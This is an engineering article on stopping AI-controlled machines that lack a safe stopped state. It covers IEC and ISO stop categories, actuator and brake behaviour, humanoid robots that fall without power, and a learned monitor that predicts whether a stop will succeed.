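# Halting AI-controlled physical systems that lack a safe stopped state

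## Switching off a controller, stopping a machine and reaching a safe state

A control system keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a speed or a water level, at or near a chosen value. The controller decides what to do next, and it may be a thermostat, a human operator, a short industrial program or an AI model. When people stop trusting a controller, their first thought is usually to shut it down. This works well for most machinery, because a machine without power can do little harm. But it works badly for an aircraft in flight, a vessel of reacting chemicals or a ventilator with a patient attached, where stopping can cause harm.

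The word "shutdown" covers three different acts. The first is ending the AI program. The second is withdrawing its control authority, meaning its power to operate the actuators (the motors, valves, heaters and brakes that act on the physical world). The third is stopping the physical process itself, such as a moving belt, a chemical reaction or a vehicle in motion. Legislators tend to merge the three, as in the EU rule that a system must "come to a halt in a safe state".

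Switching off a controller, stopping a machine and reaching a safe state can each happen without the others. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, describes a control station with one button for automatic operation and one for manual. When an operator presses the manual button, the automatic controller stops controlling the valve but keeps running, and its output follows the operator's so that switching back later causes no jolt. The process continues throughout, and the valve stays where the automatic controller left it until the operator presses another button. An operator who took over because the controller had gone wrong therefore starts from its last wrong setting.

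These distinctions matter more now that learned models have begun to enter such control loops. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, notes that some modern industrial controllers run pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robots whose models turn camera images and an instruction into physical actions. For any such robot, someone has to decide beforehand what it does when the model stops producing output.

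### The feedback loop and its clock

The Department of Energy handbook explains feedback with a water tank. A sensor measures the level, and the controller compares it with the level the operator wants, computes how far to open the supply valve, and moves the valve. The sensor then sends the new level back to the controller, which makes this a closed loop. The handbook's example of an open loop is a pump that feeds chemicals into a system at a rate set by hand. If the chemistry changes, the pump continues at the same rate until a person adjusts it. A closed loop becomes an open one when its controller stops sending commands. The tank's level may stay acceptable for a while, but if someone downstream draws more water, the valve will not adjust to compensate.

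How long "a while" lasts depends on the physical process. *The Real-Time Environment* (2015), a chapter of Hermann Kopetz's textbook on real-time computing, works this through for a vessel of liquid that a steam pipe heats. When the steam flow steps up, nothing happens at first (the object delay), and then the temperature climbs to its new level over a period called the rise time. Kopetz's rule of thumb is that the computer should take a reading at intervals shorter than a tenth of the rise time:

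d_sample < d_rise / 10

A vessel that takes ten minutes to settle would thus need a reading at least once a minute, and a mechanism that settles in 20 milliseconds would need one every 2 milliseconds. These figures also give a rough idea of how long a controller can be absent. A gap shorter than one sampling interval makes almost no difference, since the controller would have issued no new command in that time. After a gap as long as the rise time, the process has reached whatever state the last command was driving it toward.

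Kopetz says a control system should detect its own errors within about one sampling interval of its fastest critical loop, while there is still time to correct them or reach a safe state. Safety-critical loops often require a response within milliseconds or less, and human perception alone takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so Kopetz rules out direct human intervention in these loops, both in normal operation and in emergencies. A person can still order such a machine to stop, but an automatic system has to carry out the stop.

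### What actuators do when commands cease

An actuator that stops receiving commands may hold its last value, move to a default position, or stop exerting force.

According to Schneider Electric's *Controller States and Output Behavior*, typical industrial controllers let engineers choose whether outputs keep their current values or go to a default when the program stops. On Schneider's own M241 controller, however, pulsed outputs, which commonly drive motors, drop to zero even when an engineer has selected "keep current values". One stop command can therefore leave a valve open and a motor stopped. Rockwell Automation's *Specify the output state when the device is in Fault mode* describes similar options for lost communication, where an engineer sets each output separately to go off, go on or hold. Holding suits a short interruption to a controller that was working properly, but it is a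 poor choice when somebody has stopped the controller because its last command was dangerous.

Other defaults are mechanical. In one valve from the Department of Energy handbook, compressed air pushes a rubber diaphragm down against a spring and closes the valve. If the air supply fails, the spring pushes back and the valve opens. Engineers call this valve fail-open, and one that closes when the air fails fail-closed. A designer would normally want a cooling-water valve to fail open and a fuel valve to fail closed. The spring needs no software or electricity, but it responds only to the loss of air. If the AI program ends while the air supply and the last control signal persist, the spring does not move the valve. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, warns that the label describes only what happens when air or electric power fails, and gives the example of a valve that stayed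 closed after its mechanical linkage broke.

A motor stops producing force when it loses current. Whether that is harmless depends on what the motor was holding up. Industrial robot arms have brakes to hold them in place when the power is off, but an ABB manual page, *Manipulator collapses on power down*, warns of severe injuries when the brakes of a heavy arm cannot carry its weight. An underwater vehicle drifts when it loses thrust. Greensea's *Safe Modes* describes a vehicle whose thrusters go to zero if contact with the surface fails, while its hydraulic valves move to positions set in a configuration file.

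Engineers often connect the end of a program to one of these outcomes by adding a watchdog, a separate device that monitors the computer for a regular signal. If the signal doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog forces the machine into a safe state, so it only works if the machine has one. A watchdog detects a controller that has crashed or frozen, but not one that keeps sending its signal on time while issuing harmful commands. If the concern is an AI model's judgement, something else must trigger the safe state.

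### Safe state, fail-safe and fail-operational

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the definitions in the main international standard on the subject, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. It treats the equipment and its control system as separate things. On this reading, a safe state is a condition of the lift, vessel or aircraft in which the risk of harm is acceptably low and stays so for as long as needed, and switching off the controlling computer does not by itself achieve it.

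Later definitions are looser. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, defines a safe state as an operating mode of an "item", and FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European glossary for automated driving, lists that definition as the current consensus. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, adapts the IEC text so that the safe state belongs to a "functional unit". That unit may consist only of software, so a manufacturer could satisfy the definition by showing that the controller is off. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) returns to a definition closer to IEC's, in which a system in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, and judging that often means looking at the systems around it.

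A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something fails. Kopetz's example is railway signalling, where the system responds to a fault by turning every signal red and stopping all the trains. Railway signalling can be fail-safe because designers can identify a safe state and the railway can reach it quickly, so Kopetz treats fail-safety as a property of the controlled object, not the computer. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure. Flight control has to be fail-operational because an airborne aircraft has no identifiable safe state that it could reach by stopping.

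Stolte and colleagues make the scheme exact. For any combination of faults *f*, they define a value *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer does its job
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise

A value of 0 means fail-safe and −1 means fail-unsafe. If the value is 1, they compare the system's remaining performance with its nominal performance. They call the system fail-operational if the remaining performance is at least nominal and fail-degraded if it is lower, as with a car engine whose limp-home mode lets the trip continue at reduced speed. Other engineers, including Kopetz, also call a system fail-operational if it provides only a minimal level of service.

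Their worked example, an electronic steering system with two motors, shows why switching off one component can have different effects on the whole system. When motor A has a fault, it stops producing torque, which makes it fail-safe as a component. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can deliver the full steering torque, and fail-degraded if B can deliver less but still enough to drive safely. Without motor B, the loss of torque from motor A would leave a moving car without steering.

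The variable *f* matters because a system is fail-safe only with respect to particular faults, and a single combination that the designers overlooked is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system. Stolte and colleagues call knowing all the combinations "challenging to say the least". The IEC left the concept of fail-safe out of its standard because it considers the concept useful where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low. That reason also applies to large learned models, which meet neither condition.

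In factories, the usual way to reach a safe state is to remove the energy. ZVEI reports that designers of safety controls do this in almost all situations, and machinery standards categorize stops by whether and when the actuators lose power. ZVEI also says that energy should not be removed where its loss creates a hazard, such as when a clamp would release a tool.

### Safe for how long

The IEC notes in its definition of a safe state that some safe states exist only while the equipment is under continuous control, which may have to last for a short time or indefinitely. An aircraft circling an airport at a steady height and a hovering drone are both in such a state.

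Other safe states need no control but still degrade over time. Mecademic's *After being powered down for some time, the robot has changed position* says some sagging is normal when its small robot arm is left without power for a long period, because the brakes on the first three joints do not lock. The company advises moving the arm to a more stable position before switching it off.

A lift can be stopped without being in a safe state. On 30 January 2016, a maintenance crew in the Chinese city of Xi'an found a lift stuck between the tenth and eleventh floors. Dawn's *Woman found dead after a month trapped in elevator in China* (2016) reports that the workers shouted to ask whether anyone was inside, cut the power, left for the Lunar New Year holiday and did not return until 1 March. Mortimer (2016), in *Woman found dead in elevator a month after maintenance workers cut power*, reports that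 crews then found the body of a 43-year-old woman in the lift, and that police blamed the workers for failing to check. Cutting the power would have been right if the lift had been empty, but a trapped passenger was safe only for as long as a person can live without water, so reaching a safe state required opening the doors.

### Four kinds of system

Machines can be roughly sorted into four kinds by what happens without control. Some, like a conveyor belt, come to rest safely whatever their controller was doing, so switching off the controller, stopping the machine and reaching a safe state amount to much the same thing. Others, like a car, need control until they have stopped, because steering and braking determine where and how hard they stop. A third kind stays dangerous after stopping. A hot chemical reactor can go on producing heat after its feed pumps and stirrer have stopped, and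 may then need more cooling than before. The last kind performs a function that must not stop, as a ventilator does for a patient who cannot breathe unaided.

The time available differs enormously across the four.

| System | Kind | How long it can go without control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling | Comes to rest safely | No limit as far as collisions go, once the trains have stopped | *The Real-Time Environment* |
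| Small robot arm, powered down | Comes to rest safely | Long enough for ordinary use; may sag over a prolonged period | Mecademic |
| Driverless factory vehicle | Needs control until stopped | Not at all until it stands still, since the brakes must act before it reaches a person | ZVEI |
| Lift with a passenger inside | Stays dangerous after stopping | Less than a month | Mortimer |
| Clamp holding a tool | Function must not stop | Not at all; the tool can come loose when the energy goes | ZVEI |
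| Flight control in the air | Function must not stop | Often milliseconds or less, the general figure for safety-critical loops | *The Real-Time Environment* |

The month for the lift is only an upper limit, and the true figure is surely much shorter.

A machine's kind depends on its situation, so the same machine can move from one kind to another. A parked car and an aircraft at the gate both belong with the conveyor. When they are moving, they differ partly in how long they take to reach a safe state on the ground. A car can usually do so within seconds, while an aircraft may need an hour of competent flying first. Circumstances that the controller hasn't been told about can also change which kind a machine belongs to. ZVEI describes a driverless factory vehicle whose sensors look far enough ahead for it to brake before hitting anyone, until a burst pipe wets the floor and the braking distance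 grows longer than the sensors' range.

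## Stop categories and emergency stops in machinery

Most factory machines stop in one of three ways, which differ in when, or whether, the motors lose power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines these stop categories. Its current edition is *Safety of machinery* (2016), amended in 2021.

### The three stop categories

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators. The trigger can be an emergency stop button, an opened guard door or a fault detected by the control system. The moving parts then coast until friction or a brake stops them, which is why IEC 60204-1 calls this an uncontrolled stop. The load and the friction determine how long the parts take to stop and where they come to rest.

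A category 1 stop can have the same triggers as a category 0 stop, but the motors keep their power and use it to brake. The power goes off once the machine has stopped. This controlled stop leaves the machine in the same condition as a category 0 stop, usually sooner and in a more predictable position.

A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards and the motors can hold their position. The trigger is normally a routine event, such as an operator switching the machine to set-up mode. DGUV's *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a handbook from the German accident insurers' association, describes a machine tool on which somebody has to measure positions by hand. Cutting the power would lose the exact position, so the position control loop keeps running while the person works inside the machine, which stays still only as long as that loop works properly.

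Designers choose a stop category based on a risk assessment of the machine. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a drive maker's summary of the IEC rules, adds that a stop must take priority over any start function, and a category 0 stop over a category 1 stop. A person can therefore still cut the power during a controlled stop.

### What ISO 13850 adds for emergencies

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines it as a function started by a single human action to avert or reduce a hazard. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), allows only categories 0 and 1, since an emergency stop "includes the removal of the power source to the machine actuator(s)". Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motors energised, so a fault or a stray command could set them moving again.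 The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), has the same two options. Wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, also rules out category 2 for any stop in the event of danger.

Power can be removed from an actuator without switching off the whole machine. The 1996 edition also counts disengaging a clutch, or blocking the supply of fluid to a hydraulic ram, as removing power. Emergency switching off is a different function, which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from electric shock. Kollmorgen notes that it always results in a category 0 stop, so a machine that cannot tolerate one needs other protection against shock, such as covers over the live parts.

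The emergency stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, and no start command can take effect on the stopped machinery until a person resets the emergency stop. An AI program controlling a machine could keep running and issuing commands after somebody pressed the button, but none of them would move the machine. The button works only within what ISO calls its span of control, a predetermined section of the machinery, so if one AI model runs several machines, a single button may stop only some of them.

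A person resets the emergency stop by releasing the button by hand. ISO 13850 requires that the reset not start the machine, which needs a separate start command, but it does not specify who or what gives that command. If the AI program is still running and sending start commands, the machine could move soon after the reset, unless the designer reserves the start command for a person.

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safeguards. The 1996 edition describes it as a backup. Robot standards reflect this ranking in their reliability requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, ISO 10218:2025 sets a default performance level of c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, which devices such as light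 curtains trigger automatically. The scale runs from a to e, with e the most reliable. The lower requirement for the emergency stop makes sense because it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

An emergency stop must halt hazardous movements without creating additional hazards, and a person deciding whether to press the button must not have to consider what will happen next. The designer must therefore plan for the effects in advance, which may mean choosing a suitable rate of deceleration, fixing a shutdown sequence, or leaving some equipment running. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a metal workpiece while a tool cuts it. If the chuck lost current while the workpiece was spinning, the workpiece could fly off. The stop must also not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people.

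### Stop functions inside the drive

Most industrial motors whose speed has to vary get their current from an electronic drive, which shapes the current by switching it on and off very rapidly. IEC 61800-5-2, the functional safety standard for such drives, defines stop functions that Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches one to one with the stop categories. DGUV describes them as follows:

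- **Safe torque off (STO)** gives a category 0 stop. The drive stops supplying any power that could turn the motor.
- **Safe stop 1 (SS1)** gives a category 1 stop. The drive slows the motor, and safe torque off follows at standstill or after a set delay.
- **Safe stop 2 (SS2)** gives a category 2 stop. The drive slows the motor in the same way and then goes into a safe operating stop.
- **Safe operating stop (SOS)** is the condition in which a safe stop 2 ends. The motor stands still under power and resists outside forces.

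Safe torque off can mislead people because it neither disconnects the drive from the mains nor brakes the motor. DGUV requires a separate disconnecting device to protect anyone working on the wiring. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start, "not stop a motor", and that a motor without torque coasts.

A controlled stop needs a working drive, but not the controller that was sending it commands. Once the stop signal arrives, the drive can slow its motor along a stored ramp without input from the AI model that was choosing the speeds. This is enough for a single motor, but the joints of a six-joint robot arm must also slow down together, or the arm will leave its planned path while stopping.

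### A worked example: the spinning rotor

Nidec's *Drives and machine safety* (2018) recommends safe stop 1 for heavy spinning equipment such as saws, grinders and rolling mills. A short calculation shows why. Take a rotor with a moment of inertia *J* of 0.5 kg m², turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), which is an angular speed *ω* of 314 radians per second. If a constant torque *T* opposes the motion, the time to standstill is

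t = Jω / T

After a category 0 stop, only friction slows the rotor. With 1 N m of friction, it takes 0.5 × 314 / 1, or about 157 seconds, to stop and makes about 3,900 turns in that time. In a category 1 stop with 50 N m of braking from the motor, it stops in about 3 seconds and 80 turns. Removing power immediately is therefore much worse for someone whose sleeve is caught in the machine.

The category 1 stop has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the drive when the drive itself may be faulty. Designers therefore arrange for the power to go off regardless. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes the simplest version, in which a safety relay outside the drive disconnects the torque after a fixed delay. A more complex version monitors the speed during braking and can cut the torque as soon as the speed departs from the expected ramp. The table applies both versions to the same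 rotor, with a 4-second timer and a monitor that reacts in 0.1 seconds.

| What happens | Power removed | Speed at that moment | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 stop | At once | 3,000 rpm | 157 s |
| Category 1 stop, drive brakes correctly | At standstill | 0 | 3 s |
| Category 1 stop, drive produces no torque, timer acts | After 4 s | 2,920 rpm | 157 s |
| Category 1 stop, drive accelerates with 50 N m, timer acts | After 4 s | Up to 6,740 rpm | Up to 357 s |
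| Category 1 stop, drive accelerates with 50 N m, monitor acts | After 0.1 s | 3,090 rpm | 162 s |

A real motor would probably reach the limit of its supply voltage before 6,740 rpm, so the fourth row is an upper bound. Even so, with a timer alone, a faulty drive can add energy to the rotor for several seconds, and the monitor eliminates nearly all of that time. Both the timer and the monitor only prevent the motor from adding more energy, so the rotor still takes a long time to stop. If more than two minutes of coasting is dangerous, the machine also needs a mechanical brake or a guard that stays locked until the rotor has stopped.

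### Loads that power holds up

For some loads, removing the power is itself a hazard. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) covers machine parts that move up and down, such as the vertical axis of a robot that lifts engines. A vertical axis can fall when it loses power, while a horizontal one generally stays where it is. A single brake inside the motor usually holds the vertical axis in place.

A spring or a permanent magnet applies this brake and an electric current releases it, so it grips when the power fails. The brake takes a moment to close. If a load falls freely for a tenth of a second before the brake grips, it drops about 5 centimetres and reaches about 1 metre per second, and the brake then has to stop a moving load instead of holding a stationary one. Wear or a film of oil can also reduce the brake's grip below its rated value, and nobody may notice while the motor is carrying the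 load.

DGUV matches the remedy to how far a person can get underneath:

- If people cannot get under the axis, a locked guard and protection against an unexpected start are enough.
- If only their arms can reach under it, and only briefly, the machine must test its brake automatically, at least every eight hours or once a shift.
- If people have to work under it with their whole body, there must be a second, redundant device to stop it falling.

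The automatic test measures only whether the brake can hold a stationary load. DGUV warns that a brake can pass and still take slightly longer than before to stop a moving load, so it prefers category 1 stops for vertical axes, including for emergency stops, where the risk assessment permits them. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows the load and the brake only has to hold it. If the drive fails partway, however, the brake must stop the moving load.

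Emergency stops wear the brake, and Beckhoff's *Holding brake* permits at most 2,000 of them on one of the company's motor brakes, from no more than 3,000 rpm. It does not approve the brake on its own for protecting people, and suggests additional brakes, mechanical locks or a counterweight. A load balanced by a counterweight has little tendency to fall, whether or not the power is on.

Other loads need other kinds of stored energy or mechanical support. For a hydraulic cylinder, DGUV suggests a non-return valve, which traps the fluid and keeps the piston from sinking. A vacuum gripper loses its hold as air leaks in after the pump stops. A non-return valve and a small vacuum tank can delay this, but only until too much air leaks past the seals, so someone still has to lower the load. A lifting electromagnet drops its load as soon as the current stops, so it needs either a battery or permanent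 magnets that hold the load and require current only to release it.

ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, addresses held loads during routine stops. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), its first part, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, holding position, loss of power, and moving an arm without drive power. The normal stop is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions reports that the standard now treats it as a safety function, which the robot should carry out "without unintentionally releasing the load". Since September 2026, manufacturers that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, which the newer Machinery Regulation is due to replace.

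The normal stop is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch. That habit can wear out the brake before an actual emergency. If workers on three shifts a day ended each shift with an emergency stop from full speed, and the brake did the stopping, they would reach Beckhoff's limit of 2,000 stops in less than two years.

### The standstill that the categories assume

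All three stop categories end with the machine at a standstill, and the two permitted for an emergency stop also end with its actuators unpowered. DGUV states the assumption behind this by limiting its example circuits to machines for which the de-energised state is a safe state. ISO 13850 excludes machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk" and offers no alternative to an emergency stop for them.

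The categories also describe only motion and power to the actuators, not hazards such as the heat in a stopped chemical reactor. A robot that balances on two legs needs motor power to stand still, so only a category 2 stop could leave it upright, and the emergency stop rules exclude category 2.

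## Robots that fall when their power is cut

A humanoid robot keeps its balance through a feedback loop. Sensors measure how the body is leaning, a balance controller works out a correction, and motors in the ankles, knees and hips apply it before the lean grows. This loop has to run fast. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), China's first national standards for humanoids, due to take effect in April 2027, require fresh measurements of the robot's posture at least 200 times a second and recommend that each joint's controller complete its cycle within a millisecond.

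Without power, the knees and hips fold and the robot collapses. Brakes that locked the joints would not be enough, because a walking robot can spend part of each step with its weight beyond the edge of the foot on the ground. With locked joints it would then topple like a pole. If its centre of mass is at height *h* above the floor, a small lean *θ₀* past the point of balance grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/h))

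where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 m, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second, and the robot hits the floor little more than half a second later.

In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) describe two-legged robots as operating in "managed instability". They put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person.

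A robot can stay upright after the AI program that chooses its tasks is stopped, as long as its balance controller runs separately and keeps its power. If one learned model handles both the task and the balance, another controller has to take over the legs as soon as that model stops.

### The stop as a routine

A humanoid therefore has to move during an emergency stop. It can steady itself and stand, lower itself until it sits or kneels, or fall in a controlled way. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the technology chief of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop leaves a walking robot unable to catch itself. The fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

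A robot's motors stay on while it stands upright. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes a sequence in which the robot first takes up a neutral standing posture, and people can then attach it to a support harness and switch it off. Until the harness is attached, the robot is safe only under continuous control.

Because these robots need power to stay upright, their emergency stops are hard to classify. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an industrial cell whose emergency stop commands a standing halt, and tentatively likens it to a category 1 stop. The classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. If it stays on, the stop is closer to category 2, which is excluded for emergency stops. The cell's certified equipment covers only the external chain that delivers the stop command, not the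 robot's balancing software, which has to carry it out.

A robot that sits or kneels could end in a posture that needs no power, which would fit category 1 better. Agility Robotics has built a seated posture into Digit 5, the latest version of its warehouse humanoid. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that when the robot detects people nearby, it steers around them, stops or sits down.

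Agility Robotics learned from earlier versions of Digit that the stop routine has to run on board. Its *Built for the Real World* says that the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. They later put a safety computer inside the robot, along with a category 1 stop that also operates when communication drops out. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) says the computer's safety functions meet performance level d, the level that ISO 10218:2025 sets by default for protective stops. That rating does not establish that the robot will keep its balance while stopping. Agility still kept its deployed Digits behind physical barriers.

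Some safety requirements are vaguer about what the legs should do. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that a Chinese humanoid standard requires a robot that loses its connection to default to a safe state, such as "freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms". For a robot in mid-stride, freezing can only mean stopping the task while the legs keep balancing.

### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

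The proposal for a new ISO standard describes a gap in the existing ones. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill that gap with safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The standard is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home or an open shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a human operator's control. A second part will cover integrating these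 robots into particular applications.

The document was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, stage 30.20. A wider enquiry and final approval normally come before publication. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that no publication date had been announced. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will probably have to demonstrate the safety of walking robots for some time without a published standard specific to these machines.

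### The safe-stoppable envelope

A stop routine that works on an open floor may fail during a sharp turn, or while the robot is reaching into a machine. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a quantity that captures this difference. Let *x* be the robot's state at the moment the stop begins. The stopping value *V(x)* is the probability that the stop routine brings the robot to its final posture within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way:

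V(x) = Pr(x_T ∈ X_terminal for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ X_safe for all t ≤ T | x₀ = x)

Here *X_terminal* is the set of acceptable final postures and *X_safe* the set of states without such a failure. The safe-stoppable envelope contains every state for which

V(x) ≥ α

where *α* is a success probability that the designer chooses. If 97 out of 100 stops from some state would succeed, that state is inside the envelope for an *α* of 0.95 and outside it for 0.99.

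The envelope is specific to one stop routine. In the experiments, the routine brought the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position, regardless of surrounding objects. If the robot was reaching over a conveyor, an arm could hit something on its way back. A routine that first withdrew the hand might succeed from the same state, so it would have a different envelope. The envelope is a probabilistic version of the recoverable set, the states from which a fallback controller can return a system to safety without causing harm on the way.

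### Learning the envelope from simulated stops

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to estimate *V(x)* from simulated stops. Nobody can calculate *V(x)* exactly for a robot with 29 joints whose feet and hands keep making and breaking contact, and testing it on hardware would mean crashing the robot repeatedly.

Their robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid a little over four feet tall. Its task was to carry an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down. The researchers took states from runs of this task and started the stop routine from each one in simulation. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached the routine's final posture and unsafe if it fell or hit something.

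The network learns to estimate the probability that a stop will succeed, even though each label records only a single success or failure. If eight out of ten stops from similar states succeed, an estimate of 0.8 minimises its training error.

Many states teach the network little, because the robot is walking across open floor and the stop obviously works. The researchers' method, PRISM, concentrates on harder cases:

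1. Take three runs of the task, sample states at even intervals, simulate a stop from each and train a first monitor.
2. Test the monitor on a separate set of labelled states and find where its errors are largest.
3. Collect three new runs, sampling densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere.
4. Simulate the stops, add the results to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The difficult regions tend to lie near the edge of the envelope, where a small change in the robot's position determines whether the stop succeeds. Other regions are still sampled sparsely so that the monitor covers the rest of the task.

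### What the monitor recognised

The simulation tests compared PRISM with uniform sampling, which spaces states evenly along every run.

| Sampling | Runs of the task | Simulated stops | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about the same number of simulated stops, PRISM recognised nearly 10 percentage points more of the unstoppable states than uniform sampling did. But it used 54 runs instead of 30, so some of the gain may come from the greater variety of runs. When both methods used 54 runs, uniform sampling did slightly better, but PRISM needed 42% fewer simulated stops. PRISM therefore reduces the need for simulation time more than the need for recordings of the robot at work.

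In the same data, the G1's stop routine would fail in 28% to 29% of the uniformly sampled states and in about 35% of the states recorded on the real robot, although Sun and colleagues call such failures rare. Most of the danger came when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The typical failure was an upper-body collision while the legs stood still, so these results are better evidence about arm collisions than about falls.

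A more cautious decision threshold makes the monitor miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. At the most cautious setting, it caught 99.4% of unstoppable states but recognised only 62% of stoppable ones. At a middle setting, it correctly identified about 94% of each. Lower thresholds in this test make the monitor more cautious, the opposite of *α* in the definition, apparently because the network outputs a danger score.

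The monitor coped well with changes to joint damping and motor strength, but on a floor with more grip, its recognition of unstoppable states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Higher friction stops the feet from slipping slightly as the robot brakes, so its momentum can tip it over the edge of its feet. The grippier floor added roughly 510 unstoppable states to a test set of about 8,400, but the monitor recognised only about 20 more than before. If it still recognised the original unstoppable states at the same rate, it missed nearly all of the new ones.

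The researchers tested the monitor on five runs of the real G1 that were not used in training. It recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones. The states were recorded on the physical robot, but the researchers simulated the stops from those states to get the outcomes. The test therefore shows that the monitor can handle real recordings, but it does not show how closely a simulated stop matches a real one.

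### Accuracy and Safety Integrity Level 2

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% on unsafe states "fundamentally satisfies" the risk-reduction requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2. These levels grade how reliably a safety function must work. For a rarely needed function, level 2 requires an average probability of failure below 1% each time it is needed.

The two percentages measure different things. The monitor's accuracy is the share of sampled unstoppable states that it labels correctly. Failure on demand covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer, the stop routine and the motors. Even if the monitor labelled every state correctly, the robot could still fall because a motor failed. Also, if the robot is already in an unstoppable state when somebody presses the button, a correct warning comes too late for the usual stop routine to work.

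The accuracy figure also depends on which states the researchers sampled. Neighbouring states in a run are similar, so a monitor's few misses may all fall within one dangerous movement, which it would then miss every time the robot performed it. The 99.4% figure came from simulation at the most cautious setting. At the settings used in the other tests, the monitor missed about one in 17 unstoppable states on the G1 recordings and one in four on the high-friction floor. A level 2 claim would need evidence about failures of the complete stop in the robot's working conditions, and about faults in its hardware and software.

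### Stopping early or delaying the stop

Sun and colleagues propose using a monitor of this kind to trigger a stop before the robot leaves the envelope, or to hold back a stop that would fail. According to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, it currently serves as a monitor for a human operator.

Stopping early is easier to justify, since a false alarm mostly just loses working time, but the timing is difficult. The proposed rule triggers the stop when the estimated *V(x)* drops below *α*, after the robot has already left the envelope. That would still work if the probability declined gradually and *α* was high. In the G1 task, though, repeated stops from the same state nearly always had the same outcome, so *V(x)* was close to either 0 or 1 and could drop suddenly as an arm moved into a confined space. The monitor would need to estimate *V(x)* for states further along the planned movement.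 Even then, more than a quarter of the task was outside the envelope, so a G1 that always stopped in time might never pick up the object. A stop routine that works from more states, which the researchers also suggest, would be a better remedy.

Delaying a stop can make sense when the command comes from an automatic system with no urgent reason behind it, such as a low-battery warning. A robot in mid-turn could finish the turn and then stop. If a person has pressed the emergency button, the delay has a cost that the monitor does not measure. Let *F* be the harm that a failed stop would cause, *C* the harm to be expected while waiting, and *x′* the robot's state after the wait. Waiting is better only if

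C + (1 − V(x′))F < (1 − V(x))F

The monitor estimates *V(x)* but not *C*. The person may have pressed the button because the robot is crushing someone's hand, and then every second of delay adds to the injury. Beijing Daily reports that China's new standards recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Even at that speed, a robot walking towards somebody covers another metre in two seconds.

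On the G1 recordings, the monitor wrongly flagged 30% of the stoppable states, so if it could veto the button, false alarms might delay nearly a third of the stops that would have worked. A veto also conflicts with ISO 13850, which gives the emergency stop priority over all other functions.

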